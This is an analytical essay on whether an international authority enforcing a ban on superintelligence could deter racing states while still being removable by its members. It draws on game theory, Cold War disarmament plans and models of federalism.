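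Given these dangers, they argue, states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This is the assurance game that the cautious states played in the opening section. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding back is better as long as *p* is below eight ninths, so a state with these preferences would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

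This is why they believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also expect it to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states could see and tell apart from most civilian AI facilities. They concede that distributed training or much more efficient algorithms could change this. They suggest that the prospect of war may be enough to enforce a treaty once leaders understand the danger, so the treaty might not have to provide for attacks on defectors.

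In the deterrence condition, this claim means that *G* is negative. A state that expects success to harm it has no reason to race, even if nobody would intervene. The argument is strong for any government that holds these beliefs, and it means that information about the risks can partly substitute for enforcement.

The argument applies less easily to a government that doubts the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a state that sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It concedes that such a state might be reckless enough to try, but maintains that these odds are far too optimistic. If the state values success at 110 and catastrophe at −90, its expected gain is 0.95 × 110 − 0.05 × 90, or 100, as in the example above. The danger alone would deter the state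 only if it considered catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as success is good.

Some governments would not weigh human extinction that heavily, according to Katzke and Futerman, because a state that cares above all about its own survival may see total defeat by a rival as just as bad. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States goes ahead because losing control is the less likely of the two.

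Verification could solve this case by bringing the chance of Chinese cheating from 20 per cent to below 10. But if the American government put the risk of losing control at only 1 per cent, verification would have to bring the chance of cheating below 1 per cent. The less a state fears the technology, the closer to perfect its information about other states has to be. The claim that imperfect verification is enough therefore depends on states being seriously afraid of the technology.

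A state that expects to win and wants the prize, like the ambitious state in the opening section, is even harder to deter. Katzke and Futerman leave such states out by assuming that states seek security rather than expansion, because advocates of racing justify their plan that way. This is fair as a reply to those advocates, but an international authority would have to deal with governments whatever their motives. A ruler who expects superintelligence to secure his power at home might even see the concentration of power as a benefit.

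Their appeal to the prospect of war also depends on enforcement, because a state fears an attack on its data centres only if it believes that somebody can and would carry one out. The threat then comes from rivals rather than an authority, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal that relies on states' ability to sabotage each other's projects. A threat from rivals still has to meet the same conditions of probability and timing.

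The book's supplement also says that informed leaders would want a ban, but it still calls for monitoring and, if necessary, military force. It points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, since its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because North Korea did build the weapons, and building superintelligence would itself be the dangerous act. The supplement's better argument is that a coalition of major powers that believed their survival was at stake could make even a sceptical leader unwilling to take the risk. The coalition would deter that leader by raising *q* and *L*, whatever the leader thinks of AI.

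Deterring ambitious states also reassures cautious ones. The cautious state in the opening section races if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above one third. If it considers its rival equally likely to be cautious or ambitious, it will race. A credible threat against ambitious states would lower its estimate of the probability that its rival will race, even if the rival is cautious and needed no threat.

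### Why a durable agreement is harder to reach

An agreement also has to last for its threats to remain credible, and this makes governments bargain harder over its terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two stages. Two states first argue over which of two agreements to adopt, each holding out in the hope that the other will give in. They then have to enforce the one they chose, although each could gain for a while by cheating.

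In the enforcement stage, let *z* be what a state receives per year from the agreement, *a* what it receives per year while cheating undetected, *c* its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, *r* the rate at which it discounts the future and Δ the time before the other side can detect and answer a violation. If both sides stop cooperating for good after any violation, cheating does not pay as long as

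*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

An agreement is therefore easier to enforce if states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from cheating and lose a lot when cooperation ends. With *z* = 0.5, *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, states could take almost seven years to respond to cheating and still deter each other.

That tolerance disappears if a defector can win outright, because the threat to stop cooperating works only if the other side can still carry it out. Fearon observes in a note on civil wars that a faction that seizes power may eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, so they cannot retaliate. A state that wins a race for decisive advantage could do the same. If breakout takes a year, a response after seven years comes too late, however much both states value the future.

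At the bargaining stage, by contrast, states that expect an agreement to last have more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will affect them for longer. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and getting their preferred terms is worth 20 per cent more to them than accepting the other side's. In the slowest equilibrium, the average wait for an agreement is one year, and the two sides agree within that year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount by only 5 per cent, the average wait doubles to two years.

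Fearon sees this pattern in the early Cold War. American officials said in the 1950s that they could not verify disarmament, but he thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle. In 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. When satellites made monitoring easier in the 1960s, the two governments began serious talks on missiles and missile defences. They spent much of their effort arguing over which weapons to count and how many each side could keep.

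The parties to an AI agreement would have similar disputes over whose chips to count, how many each country may run and who sits on the council. If nobody could later change or remove the authority, a bad bargain would be permanent. A leading state that expected its advantage to grow might keep racing while it waited for better terms, as Dulles recommended. But if both sides came to see each month of racing as very dangerous, they would have less reason to hold out.

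Tingley finds that a state expecting to become weaker has more reason to choose war the more it values the future, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the rival's own later strength. A government that expected an authority to strengthen its rivals over time might therefore prefer a confrontation before joining.

Fearon's result does not show that every lasting agreement will meet long delays. His main model allows only two possible agreements, and he acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can offer many compromises. His historical evidence is only a preliminary assessment. He does find that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. If the same holds for an authority with a fixed term, governments might agree on it more quickly than on a permanent one. But a state willing to wait before defecting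 would know when the term ends and could have its chips and engineers ready by then.

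## The argument that power to enforce is power to stay

An authority that can stop a powerful state from racing can overrule that state by force. Critics infer that the same force would protect the authority against anyone who tried to remove it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To deter every likely defector, the authority must be able to overcome the strongest of them.
2. Whoever tries to remove the authority will be no harder to overcome than the strongest defector.
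3. The authority can therefore defeat anyone who tries to remove it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise is close to what deterrence requires, at least for an authority that relies on superior strength. The second premise often goes unstated. Several states might rebel together to remove the authority, but the premise seems obvious to someone who pictures one state rebelling alone.

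### Earlier versions of the argument

American officials faced this problem in the early 1960s, when they planned for a world without national armies. They reasoned that countries would not disarm unless something else protected them, so *Freedom From War* (1961), the Kennedy administration's disarmament programme, proposed a United Nations Peace Force.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) turned the programme into a treaty outline. The parties would cut their major armaments by 30 per cent over three years and halve the remainder over the next three, leaving 35 per cent. After that, they would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order. Meanwhile, the Peace Force would grow until "no state could challenge it".

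The outline says "no state", in the singular, and sets a minimum strength for the Peace Force but no maximum, so it doesn't settle whether several states together could challenge the force. Its general provisions cover amendments and a conference on revision, but not withdrawal, and the obligations continue indefinitely after the last stage. However, states would supply the Peace Force's personnel.

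Lincoln Bloomfield, an American political scientist, edited a special journal issue on international forces. In his *Foreword* (1963), he observed that the policy amounted to limited world government under another name and suspected that its sponsors had not fully understood what it implied. He also worried about where the force would be based and who would command it, because a single nation might seize it.

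Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, doubted that such an authority would deter anyone through strength alone. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), he asked whether its threats of massive retaliation would be credible and whether it might suffer a surprise attack. He also asked whether its members would have the resolve to make a terrible collective decision when a state broke the rules a little at a time. If they lacked that resolve, the authority could satisfy the first premise and still fail to deter.

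Schelling returned to the subject in Bloomfield's special issue. *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers how an international military authority would relate to industrial powers that had given up their nuclear weapons. Schelling doubted that anyone would find an ideal strategy for it, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding their own. He left open who would command the force, but mentioned that a distrustful political body might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. This would make it harder for one general to seize power, but also harder to respond quickly to a violation.

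*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), part of a study for the agency that published the outline, takes up another of Schelling's points. Unless the force were purely ceremonial, it would need a strategy, and that strategy would influence world politics so much that states would compete to control it. A state might therefore prefer capturing the authority to removing it.

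Political economists know a more general version of the argument. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1992) starts from the problem that a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that whoever enforces property rights must be able to make people obey, and a government that can do this can also override those rights for its own benefit.

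Weingast studied how England and the United States limited their governments, largely through federalism, in which a union has to restrain both its members and its centre. He did not conclude that the problem has no solution. His problem also differs from removal, because a government that can take any one citizen's house may still fall if enough citizens act together.

### Positions in the current debate

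Among governments, the United States comes closest to making the critics' argument. When Kratsios rejected a "globalist scheme of control," he treated an effective authority as a threat in itself, although he did not set out the argument's premises. Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning within one country when they warn about the few people who would command a superintelligence.

Unlike the critics, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, favours strong enforcement. In his Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he calls for voluntary pledges by AI companies to lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body, but he does not discuss how states could remove that body. MIRI also favours strong enforcement, but it admits that this carries some risk of authoritarian rule. It does not need to refute the critics, because someone who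 thinks superintelligence would kill everyone may accept an authority that is hard to remove.

### The condition for having both

Suppose for now that a single number can measure each side's power, that the stronger side always wins, and that allies can add their numbers together. Let *D* be the power of the strongest state or group that the authority has to deter. Let *R* be the power of the weakest group that its founders want to be able to remove it, and let *A* be the power of the authority. The authority can overcome defectors if *A* is greater than *D*, and the removers can overcome the authority if *R* is greater than *A*. Both are true when

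*D* < *A* < *R*.

The critics' second premise is, in effect, that *R* is never greater than *D*. This is correct if the founders want every state to be able to overthrow the authority alone, because *R* is then the power of the weakest state, but it may not be if they want removal to require a coalition.

An authority's own force is the means of enforcement that it holds itself and keeps when members leave. Suppose five states have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units of power, and an authority has 50 units of its own force. The authority then has a third of the world's total of 150 units. It can overcome any single state, but not every coalition.

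| States acting together | Combined power | Result against an authority with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | The authority wins |
| 15 + 10 + 10 | 35 | The authority wins |
| 40 + 10 | 50 | An even match |
| 40 + 15 | 55 | The states win |
| 25 + 15 + 10 + 10 | 60 | The states win |
| 40 + 25 | 65 | The states win |

The four smaller states can remove the authority without the strongest. The strongest can also remove it with help from either of the next two. No state can block removal or carry it out alone.

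The result depends on which coalitions the founders promise can remove the authority. If the promise covers any three of the five states, the weakest such group has only 35 units. *R* is then below *D*, which is 40, so no value of *A* works. If it covers any four, the weakest group has 60 units, and any *A* between 40 and 60 works. A vote by three states might still be enough if the authority's officials accepted it, but those states could not force out officials who refused to go.

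Suppose four states have 75, 15, 5 and 5 units. To deter the strongest, the authority needs more than 75 units of its own, or over three sevenths of the world's total. If it has 78, the three weaker states can never remove it on their own, because they have only 25 between them. The strongest state can remove it with the help of just one of the smallest, which would bring their total to 80.

In this world, the state the authority most needs to restrain can veto the authority's removal. If officials began to favour that state, the other three could do nothing about it.

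The two worlds differ because of the strongest state's share, *s*, of states' combined power. To deter that state, *A* must be greater than *s*. For the other states to be able to remove the authority without the strongest state's help, *A* must be less than 1 − *s*. Both conditions can hold only if *s* is less than one half, so the critics' conclusion is false in general. A weaker version is true when one state holds more than half the power, because the other states then cannot remove an authority strong enough to deter that state without its help.

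The 1962 outline would have tackled this problem by reducing *D*. If the strongest state in the second world disarmed from 75 units to 20, the other three together would have more power than it did. An authority with 22 units could then deter each state individually and still lose to those three combined. But the strongest state would first have to give up nearly three quarters of its power.

A disarmed world would also be easier to destabilize. Schelling warned that an arms race might be more violent if it began from a low level of arms, because a state could gain an advantage more easily. In the disarmed version of the second world, a state that secretly added 10 units would go from 20 to 30 and overtake the authority. In the first world, the same addition would take the strongest state from 40 to 50, only matching the authority.

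### When members lend the force

Borrowed force is the means of enforcement that members lend to the authority and can take back. An authority that relies on it has more power against some states than others, because a state that defects will not lend anything for use against itself.

In the first world, the strongest state has 40 units and the other four can lend the authority a total of 60, which is enough to deter the strongest state if they all contribute. The authority can still deter it if one of the three smallest states withdraws, but not if two of them do or if the state with 25 units does.

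Suppose that each of the four honours its promise with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The authority then has enough power about 87 per cent of the time. If detection and effective action each have a 0.95 chance of success, as in the previous section, the overall chance of stopping the defector is about 0.79, just below the 0.80 needed for deterrence in that section's main example. The members' unreliability therefore leaves the authority slightly short of deterrence, even though they have promised it enough power.

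In the second world, the others can lend only 25 units against the strongest state's 75, so they cannot deter it. Against the state with 15 units, the authority can call on 85, but 75 of those come from the strongest state and only 10 from the two smallest. The authority would therefore enforce the limit against the second-strongest state only when the strongest wanted it to.

| States' power | Own force | Borrowed force |
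|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 15, 10, 10 | 50 units deter any single state, and several coalitions can remove the authority | The others can deter the strongest state if enough of them contribute |
| 75, 15, 5, 5 | Deterring the strongest state takes more than 75 units, and nobody can then remove the authority without it | The others cannot deter the strongest state |

If an authority borrows its force from states, it can no longer act against the strongest state once that state holds half the power. At that same point, the other states can no longer remove the authority without the strongest state's help, because both tasks depend on the combined power of those other states.

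An authority is much easier to remove when its force is borrowed, since members can recall what they lent without fighting a war. But their ability to recall it also makes deterrence fragile. In the first world, the state with 25 units could end the threat against the strongest state by refusing to take part.

A world body needs more than its own troops to have a force that is independent of its members. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* rejects a suggestion from some early readers that states could keep control of their arms factories, contracts and patents, and use them only as agents of the world body. It does so because a force that no state can challenge must not depend on anything a state can withhold. An AI authority would have the same difficulty. If its data centres used a member's electricity, that member could switch them off, so the authority's force would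 partly depend on the member, whatever the treaty said.

The location of the bases matters for the same reason. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers who drafted a plan for world law, wanted to put the main bases on easily defended islands or peninsulas. Sohn later suggested Iceland, Malta and Ceylon, among others. Their plan would also have limited each country to 3 per cent of the force and barred citizens of the 12 most populous countries from the top command.

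The 1965 article found no evidence that this plan was practical and preferred Schelling's idea of stationing the force inside the larger industrial countries. A force based there would be close to the states it most needed to deter, but those states could also surround and seize it. A force based on islands could more easily survive a quarrel with its hosts, so it would be harder to remove.

### What current shares of compute imply

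Miailhe estimates that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of global AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. This leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else, as in the second world above. He gives neither a date nor a source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. But the American share would still be more than half if it were 20 points lower.

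If compute measured power, an authority that relied on its own force would need more compute than the United States to deter it. Force borrowed from all the other countries would not be enough, because together they have only a third as much compute as the United States. The United States and China together would hold 90 per cent of the power, so they could remove any authority of a plausible size if they agreed to.

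Compute is an imperfect measure of power, for several reasons:

- It leaves out military force. Russia has a small share of the world's AI chips, but it could destroy any data centre with a nuclear missile.
- Private companies own most of the chips. A government may have to pass laws or seize property before it can use them, and some of the companies' chips are in other countries.
- A count of installed chips ignores who can make more. Taiwan and the Netherlands have few AI data centres compared with the United States, but their companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them.
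- The same chips are worth more to a state with better algorithms.

These reasons do not all reduce the American share. American companies design most of the leading chips and run large data centres abroad, so a measure based on control might give the United States more than 75 per cent. A measure based on nuclear weapons would give it less than half, because Russia has about as many as the United States.

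How power is measured therefore affects whether an authority could be both effective and removable. If it is measured in nuclear weapons, no state has most of the power, which resembles the first world. But the combined power of allies isn't the sum of their nuclear weapons, since even a few weapons that survive an attack may deter an opponent with a much larger arsenal.

### What remains of the argument

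The authority cannot deter a coalition able to remove it, because *R* is greater than *A* whatever the coalition's motives. In the first world, the states with 40 and 25 units could overthrow the authority either to end its abuses or to resume building advanced AI.

This weakness is less serious than it looks from the numbers. Once the authority was gone, the two states would be racing each other, and the weaker would start well behind, so it might prefer to keep an authority that restrained its stronger partner. The two could avoid a race by building AI jointly, but each would have to trust the other not to take the results and continue alone.

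A government that wants to race can also pose as a reformer, accusing the authority of corruption to win over members whose complaints are genuine. Those members then have to judge whether the accusation is true.

Suppose the authority has a 5 per cent chance of becoming abusive within a decade, and that reformers will demand its removal if it does. If it stays honest, there is a 20 per cent chance that a would-be racer makes the same demand. Only about 21 per cent of such demands would reflect real abuse (0.05 out of 0.24). Members who know this will usually refuse to support removal, so they may leave a tyrannical authority in place.

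Independent auditors would improve these odds. If they confirmed 90 per cent of true accusations and wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of false ones, the chance that a confirmed accusation is true would rise to about 70 per cent. The auditors would have to be independent of the accuser as well as the authority, since either might bribe or threaten them.

Members could also ask the accuser to keep its chips under inspection while they replaced the authority. A state that wants reform loses little by agreeing, but one that wants to race would give up what it hoped to gain from the removal. This test works only if the inspectors can continue without the officials the members want to remove.

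### Why one number is not enough

The calculations so far assume that the same kind of power decides every contest, but stopping an AI project and surviving a rebellion may take different kinds. An authority with no soldiers might stop a defector by withholding chips, and the defector's army could then occupy the authority's headquarters. Such an authority might deter even a state strong enough to overthrow it alone, provided that overthrowing it did not restore the state's supply of chips.

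Some kinds of power cannot be kept at an intermediate level. If an authority had the only nuclear weapons in a disarmed world, it could defeat every coalition of national police forces, so *A* would be far above any possible *R*. American officials considered arming the United Nations in this way. According to a Wilson Center paper, the Eisenhower administration rejected a proposal called "Atoms for Police", but the idea survived as a tenuous part of Kennedy's disarmament plan. The 1962 outline describes the Peace Force's weapons only as "agreed types of armaments". A superintelligence under the authority's control could cause the same problem if it gave the authority a decisive military advantage.

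The advantage of attack or defence matters too. Suppose that an attacker needs *k* times the defender's power to win. The authority must attack a defector's project, so *A* has to exceed *kD*. The removers must attack the authority, so *R* has to exceed *kA*. Together these conditions require

*R* > *k*²*D*.

In the first world, the four smaller states have 60 units and the strongest has 40, so *k* can be no higher than about 1.22. If attackers need a 50 per cent advantage, the authority must have more than 60 units, and its removers must have more than 90. Only all five states together have that much. Poor coordination would make removal harder still. If it reduced the four smaller states to 80 per cent of their combined strength, they would have 48 units and would lose even to the original authority with 50.

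If attack is easier than defence, the authority is easier to remove, but a defector can also strike it first. Schelling's worry about surprise attack applies here, especially if the authority keeps its chips in a few large data centres.

The critics' second premise also leaves out the people who would carry out the authority's orders. They may obey when it acts against a state that is breaking a widely supported ban, but refuse when it acts against states with a just complaint. If three in ten refused, an authority with 50 units would have only 35 to use against reformers. The strongest state in the first world could then overthrow it alone, but the authority could still use all 50 units if that state began to race.

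*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* gives reasons to take disobedience seriously. According to its notes, the French government in 1961 disbanded paratrooper battalions that it considered unruly and liable to mutiny. It adds that mutinies have often destroyed commanders' power while leaving the chain of command intact on paper.

But disobedience may also protect defectors, since soldiers from a racing state might refuse to attack their own country. Soldiers recruited elsewhere to avoid this might be less reluctant to fire on reformers. To stop a commander from seizing power, Sohn proposed putting the force under a committee of five or seven people, preferably all from small nations. According to the article, he offered no evidence that a committee could command an army.

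An authority's legitimacy affects the states that lend it force as well as the soldiers who serve it. Members are more likely to contribute force against a violation if they think the authority has been fair, so an authority that relies on borrowed force has a reason to behave well. An authority with its own force can act without their goodwill as long as its personnel obey. If AI systems replaced most of those personnel and reliably followed orders, it would need almost no one's goodwill.

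Finally, *D*, *A* and *R* can change. In the first world, an authority with 50 units of power can lose to the four smaller states, which together have 60. If its power grew 10 per cent a year while theirs stayed the same, it would overtake them in just under two years. If instead the strongest state's power grew at that rate from 40 units, that state would overtake the authority during the third year. An authority that began with the right amount of power could therefore become impossible to remove, or unable to deter, before its members finished their first review of the treaty.

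The danger of outgrowing *R* is greatest if the authority keeps developing AI while forbidding everyone else to do so. MAGIC, the proposed sole developer of frontier AI, would do this. The 1962 outline would have allowed something similar with weapons by stopping states' military research except for work in support of the Peace Force. An authority that also stopped its own development would avoid this route to permanence, but it could fall behind a defector who made progress in secret.

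## How a union can restrain both its members and its centre

The condition *D* < *A* < *R* compares how strong each side is, but each side's expectations about what the others will do also matter. A federation, a union of states under a central government, depends heavily on such expectations. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) argues that every federation needs something to stop the central government from overwhelming the members and the members from free-riding, which means enjoying what the others provide without contributing.

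Making it easier to restrain the members usually makes it harder to restrain the centre, and vice versa. If the members give the centre a large army and the power to tax, it can protect them and make each pay its share, but they will find it harder to stop it from taking more than they agreed. If they keep the centre weak, each member can safely withhold its share, as American states did under the Articles of Confederation. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) applies the same reasoning to post-Soviet Russia.

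A global AI authority would need to restrain both its members and its officials. Members would have to observe the limit on AI, admit inspectors and lend money, chips or troops, and each would prefer to leave this to the others. Officials might misuse what members gave them. No higher body could enforce the authority's treaty, so the arrangement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that both officials and members do better by keeping the rules than by breaking them.

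### When states can manage without a centre

De Figueiredo and Weingast first model *n* states with no centre. In each round, a state can contribute one unit to a common good or keep it. Contributions grow in value by a factor θ, and all the states share the result equally. With six states and a θ of 1.5, each contribution creates 1.5 units of benefit but returns only 0.25 to the state that made it. If the states play only once, each does better by keeping its unit.

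If they play repeatedly, they can threaten to stop contributing for good as soon as anyone shirks. Let δ be the weight that states give to the next round compared with the present one. The threat works if

δ ≥ (*n* − θ)/(θ(*n* − 1)).

For the six states above, δ must be at least 0.6. If it falls to 0.5, only groups of up to three can cooperate.

This assumes that every state can see what the others have done. Hidden shirking makes cooperation harder, and it gives the members a reason to create a centre that can fine shirkers.

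### The model with a centre

Each round now has three steps:

1. Each member contributes one unit, shirks or leaves for good.
2. Chance exposes each shirker with probability *q*.
3. The centre spends *x* units on services for each member, which are worth θ*x* to that member, and decides which members to fine an amount *f*.

The centre keeps any contributions and fines it does not spend. The members contribute as long as it provides the agreed amount, *x*, and all of them leave if it ever provides less. They all stop contributing if it fines a member that has not been exposed by chance as a shirker. The centre provides *x* and fines every exposed shirker.

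Both sides keep to this bargain under three conditions:

- *qf* ≥ 1. Shirking saves a member one unit, so the expected fine must be at least as large.
- *x* ≥ 1/θ. Otherwise members get back less than they contribute, and they leave.
- *x* ≤ δ. The centre keeps 1 − *x* per member in every round, which is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − δ) over time. This must be at least the one unit per member that it could take now by providing nothing.

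The proof of the last condition overlooks a temptation. A centre that is about to break the bargain could also fine every member in the same round, so it would take 1 + *f* from each. The condition then becomes

*x* ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + *f*).

A larger fine makes members less likely to shirk, but it also lowers this ceiling, because the centre gains more by abusing its power. In their conclusion, de Figueiredo and Weingast come close to this point by suggesting that a later model should let the centre's penalties grow with its power. The abstract of the published version, *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo 2005), lists the centre's ability to penalize among the things a federation must trade off.

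Suppose there are four members, θ is 2, δ is 0.9, *q* is 0.8, *f* is 1.5 and the agreed *x* is 0.7. The table shows what each side gets by keeping or breaking the bargain.

| Temptation | Value of keeping the bargain | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| A member shirks for one round | 0.4 | 0.2, after an expected fine of 1.2 |
| A member leaves for good | 4 over time | 0 |
| The centre keeps all contributions | 12 over time | 4 at once |
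| The centre keeps all contributions and fines everyone | 12 over time | 10 at once |

Both threats work, but the centre gains only slightly by keeping the bargain. If the members doubled the fine to 3, the centre would break the bargain to take 16 at once.

Poor detection has a similar effect because it requires larger fines. If each shirker had only a one-in-five chance of being exposed, the fine would have to be at least 5, which would lower the ceiling on *x* to 0.4. Members leave if *x* is below 0.5, so no bargain would work. Better inspection allows smaller fines, so it helps with both problems.

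Inspection can also give the centre information it could misuse. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that China's provinces became safer from the national government in the 1980s partly because that government dismantled much of its planning and spying apparatus. Ideally, an AI authority's inspectors would learn little beyond whether a data centre was breaking the limit.

### What it costs to leave

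The model so far lets members leave without losing anything. In a fuller version, a member that leaves loses an amount *c*, and it stays as long as *x* is at least (1 − *c*(1 − δ))/θ. If *c* is 2 in the example, this minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The centre could then return services worth only 0.8 for each unit contributed without any member leaving.

Members that would lose more by leaving get worse terms, because the centre can offer each member just enough to keep it. A more powerful centre may also provide better services, so when the members design the union, they accept that leaving would cause them some loss. If the centre designs the union, it increases its own power until the member that would lose the most by leaving is barely willing to join.

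The MIRI draft's requirement that a departing state surrender its chip clusters is a barrier to leaving of this kind. By this reasoning, the requirement would weaken members' bargaining position against the authority long before any of them tried to leave.

### Agreeing on what counts as overreach

The members' threat depends on all of them leaving, and the centre can try to divide them. Suppose the centre in the example takes 10 at once and then offers one member an *x* of 0.6 to stay. The member gets 0.2 per round by staying and nothing by leaving. The centre keeps 0.4 per round, worth 3.6 from the next round onwards. Its total is 13.6, more than the 12 it would have earned honestly, so the centre gains from abuse if even one member accepts such an offer.

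Members may also fail to act together because they disagree about whether the centre has done anything wrong. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Citizens can restrain officials if enough of them react to the same violation, but their situations differ, so they struggle to agree on what to react to. Clear written limits can help because each citizen can then expect the others to recognise a violation too.

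de Figueiredo and Weingast add this idea to their model by letting the members vote, before play begins, on the level of *x* below which they will all leave. They choose the highest level that the centre would still accept, which is 0.75 in the example once fines are included. This gives members the largest possible share and also produces the most benefit overall, since the centre's spending creates value only when it reaches them. At exactly that level, however, the centre gains as much by breaking the bargain as by keeping it. Members who were unsure of its calculations would be wise to ask for somewhat less.

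A limit on the centre's power works badly if each member interprets it for itself. In the nullification crisis of 1828–1833, South Carolina claimed that a state could, on its own, declare a federal law unconstitutional and set it aside. This power would have protected states from federal abuse, but it would also have let them ignore laws they merely disliked. President Andrew Jackson defeated the claim partly by building wide agreement on a narrow role for the federal government.

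The understanding need not be written down, as a case from China suggests. After the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take back fiscal powers that the provinces had gained. The governor of Guangdong refused at a meeting of provincial governors, and so many others sided with him that Li backed down. De Figueiredo and Weingast concede that their cases are not conclusive, and this one does not show how the governors would have fared against a leader willing to dismiss them all.

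An AI treaty could make some violations by the authority easy to recognise. If it barred the authority from seizing clusters below a stated number of chips, every member could tell when the authority had broken that rule, whereas members would argue about whether it had met a duty to act "reasonably". The hardest cases would involve secret evidence. If the authority closed a country's data centre and said it could not reveal why, the other members would not know whether this was enforcement or abuse. They would need a trusted group of their own representatives with access to the evidence.

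### Why a removable ruler can promise more

The power to remove the centre can make it stronger as well as protect against it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) starts from a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them afterwards. Once in power, the leader no longer needs them until the next challenge and may be tempted to keep everything. The supporters foresee this, so they may refuse to help.

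In his model, challengers arrive at random, and each side's chance of winning depends on how many supporters it has. He compares three kinds of leader. If an absolute leader cheats one supporter, the others do not find out. Under a weak court, supporters share their grievances and can all refuse to help against the next challenger. Under a strong court, they can bring the leader down immediately.

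In Myerson's numerical example, power yields an income of 90 per year and challengers arrive every five years on average. An absolute leader cannot recruit anyone against a rival with more than about 12 supporters, and a leader with a weak court cannot do so against a rival with more than about 16. Leaders with strong courts recruit 30 supporters each and pay them 83 per cent of the income.

A leader who stops paying supporters can keep the whole income until the next challenge. That income is worth 360, whereas an honest leader facing a rival with 30 supporters can expect at most about 109. Only the threat of immediate removal outweighs this temptation. A leader who accepts that threat gives up some freedom but can recruit enough supporters to win.

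Tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are an obvious objection, because they abused even their own courtiers and kept them too suspicious of each other to act together. Myerson regards such cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged what the leader would become, but states founding an AI authority could make the same mistake.

If the argument carries over to an AI authority, states will be more willing to join and supply it when they can remove it. In the earlier example, five states have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units of power, and the authority borrows its force from them. If the state with 25 stays out because it fears an authority that nobody could remove, the authority cannot deter the strongest state, even if it is permanent. If a right of removal persuades that state to join, the authority again has enough power, and a small risk of removal need not prevent deterrence.

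Removability helps here only because the hesitant state feared that the authority would abuse its power. It would not attract a state that stays out because it wants to race, and it might attract one that hopes to disable the authority from within.

### Promises to members and threats against them

Myerson's result is about promises. A leader's supporters believe he will reward them because they can punish him if he does not. But deterrence depends on credible threats. Being removable makes an authority's promises more credible, but how it affects the credibility of the authority's threats depends on who can remove it.

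In his model, supporters help their leader fight outsiders, so no supporter is also a target. Members of an AI authority, especially the United States, could be both supporters and targets. If the United States could remove the authority alone, it would have good reason to trust the authority's promises but little reason to fear its threats. If removal also required several other states to agree, the United States would fear the threats more but trust the promises less.

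Members could even use their power of removal to support the authority's threats, by making clear in advance that they will dismiss officials who ignore a proven violation. Myerson notes that supporters can hold a leader to any obligation whose violation would destroy their trust, even one that does not concern their own rewards. The defector and its allies would have to be too weak to block the dismissal.

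### When a race can be won only once

Both models assume there will be further rounds. In the federal model, δ can stand for the chance of another round as well as for patience. If there were only one round, the centre would fine everyone and no member would want to contribute.

Suppose each round lasts a year, states discount the future by 10 per cent a year as before, and each year someone might win the race and end the arrangement. With the agreed *x* at 0.7, the bargain breaks down once the yearly chance of that exceeds about 2 per cent. If the chance is higher, members could keep the centre loyal by accepting a lower *x*, but at about 11 per cent they would have to accept 0.5, where the union is worth nothing to them. Governments that expect superintelligence within a few years could easily believe the chance is higher than that.

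An authority that could defeat its members outright would be even harder to restrain. If it broke the bargain in the example, it would take 10 immediately. It might also disarm the members and take all their future contributions, which would be worth another 36. It would gain by trying if its chance of disarming them exceeded about 5.6 per cent. The members' threat to leave fails here because, once disarmed, they could not carry it out.

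The same problem weakens the centre's threat against a racing member. If members can refuse a fine and leave, the most a fine can make a member lose is the value of its future in the union, which is 3.6 in the example. That threat may be enough to make a government pay its dues, but not to deter one that expects racing to bring lasting supremacy.

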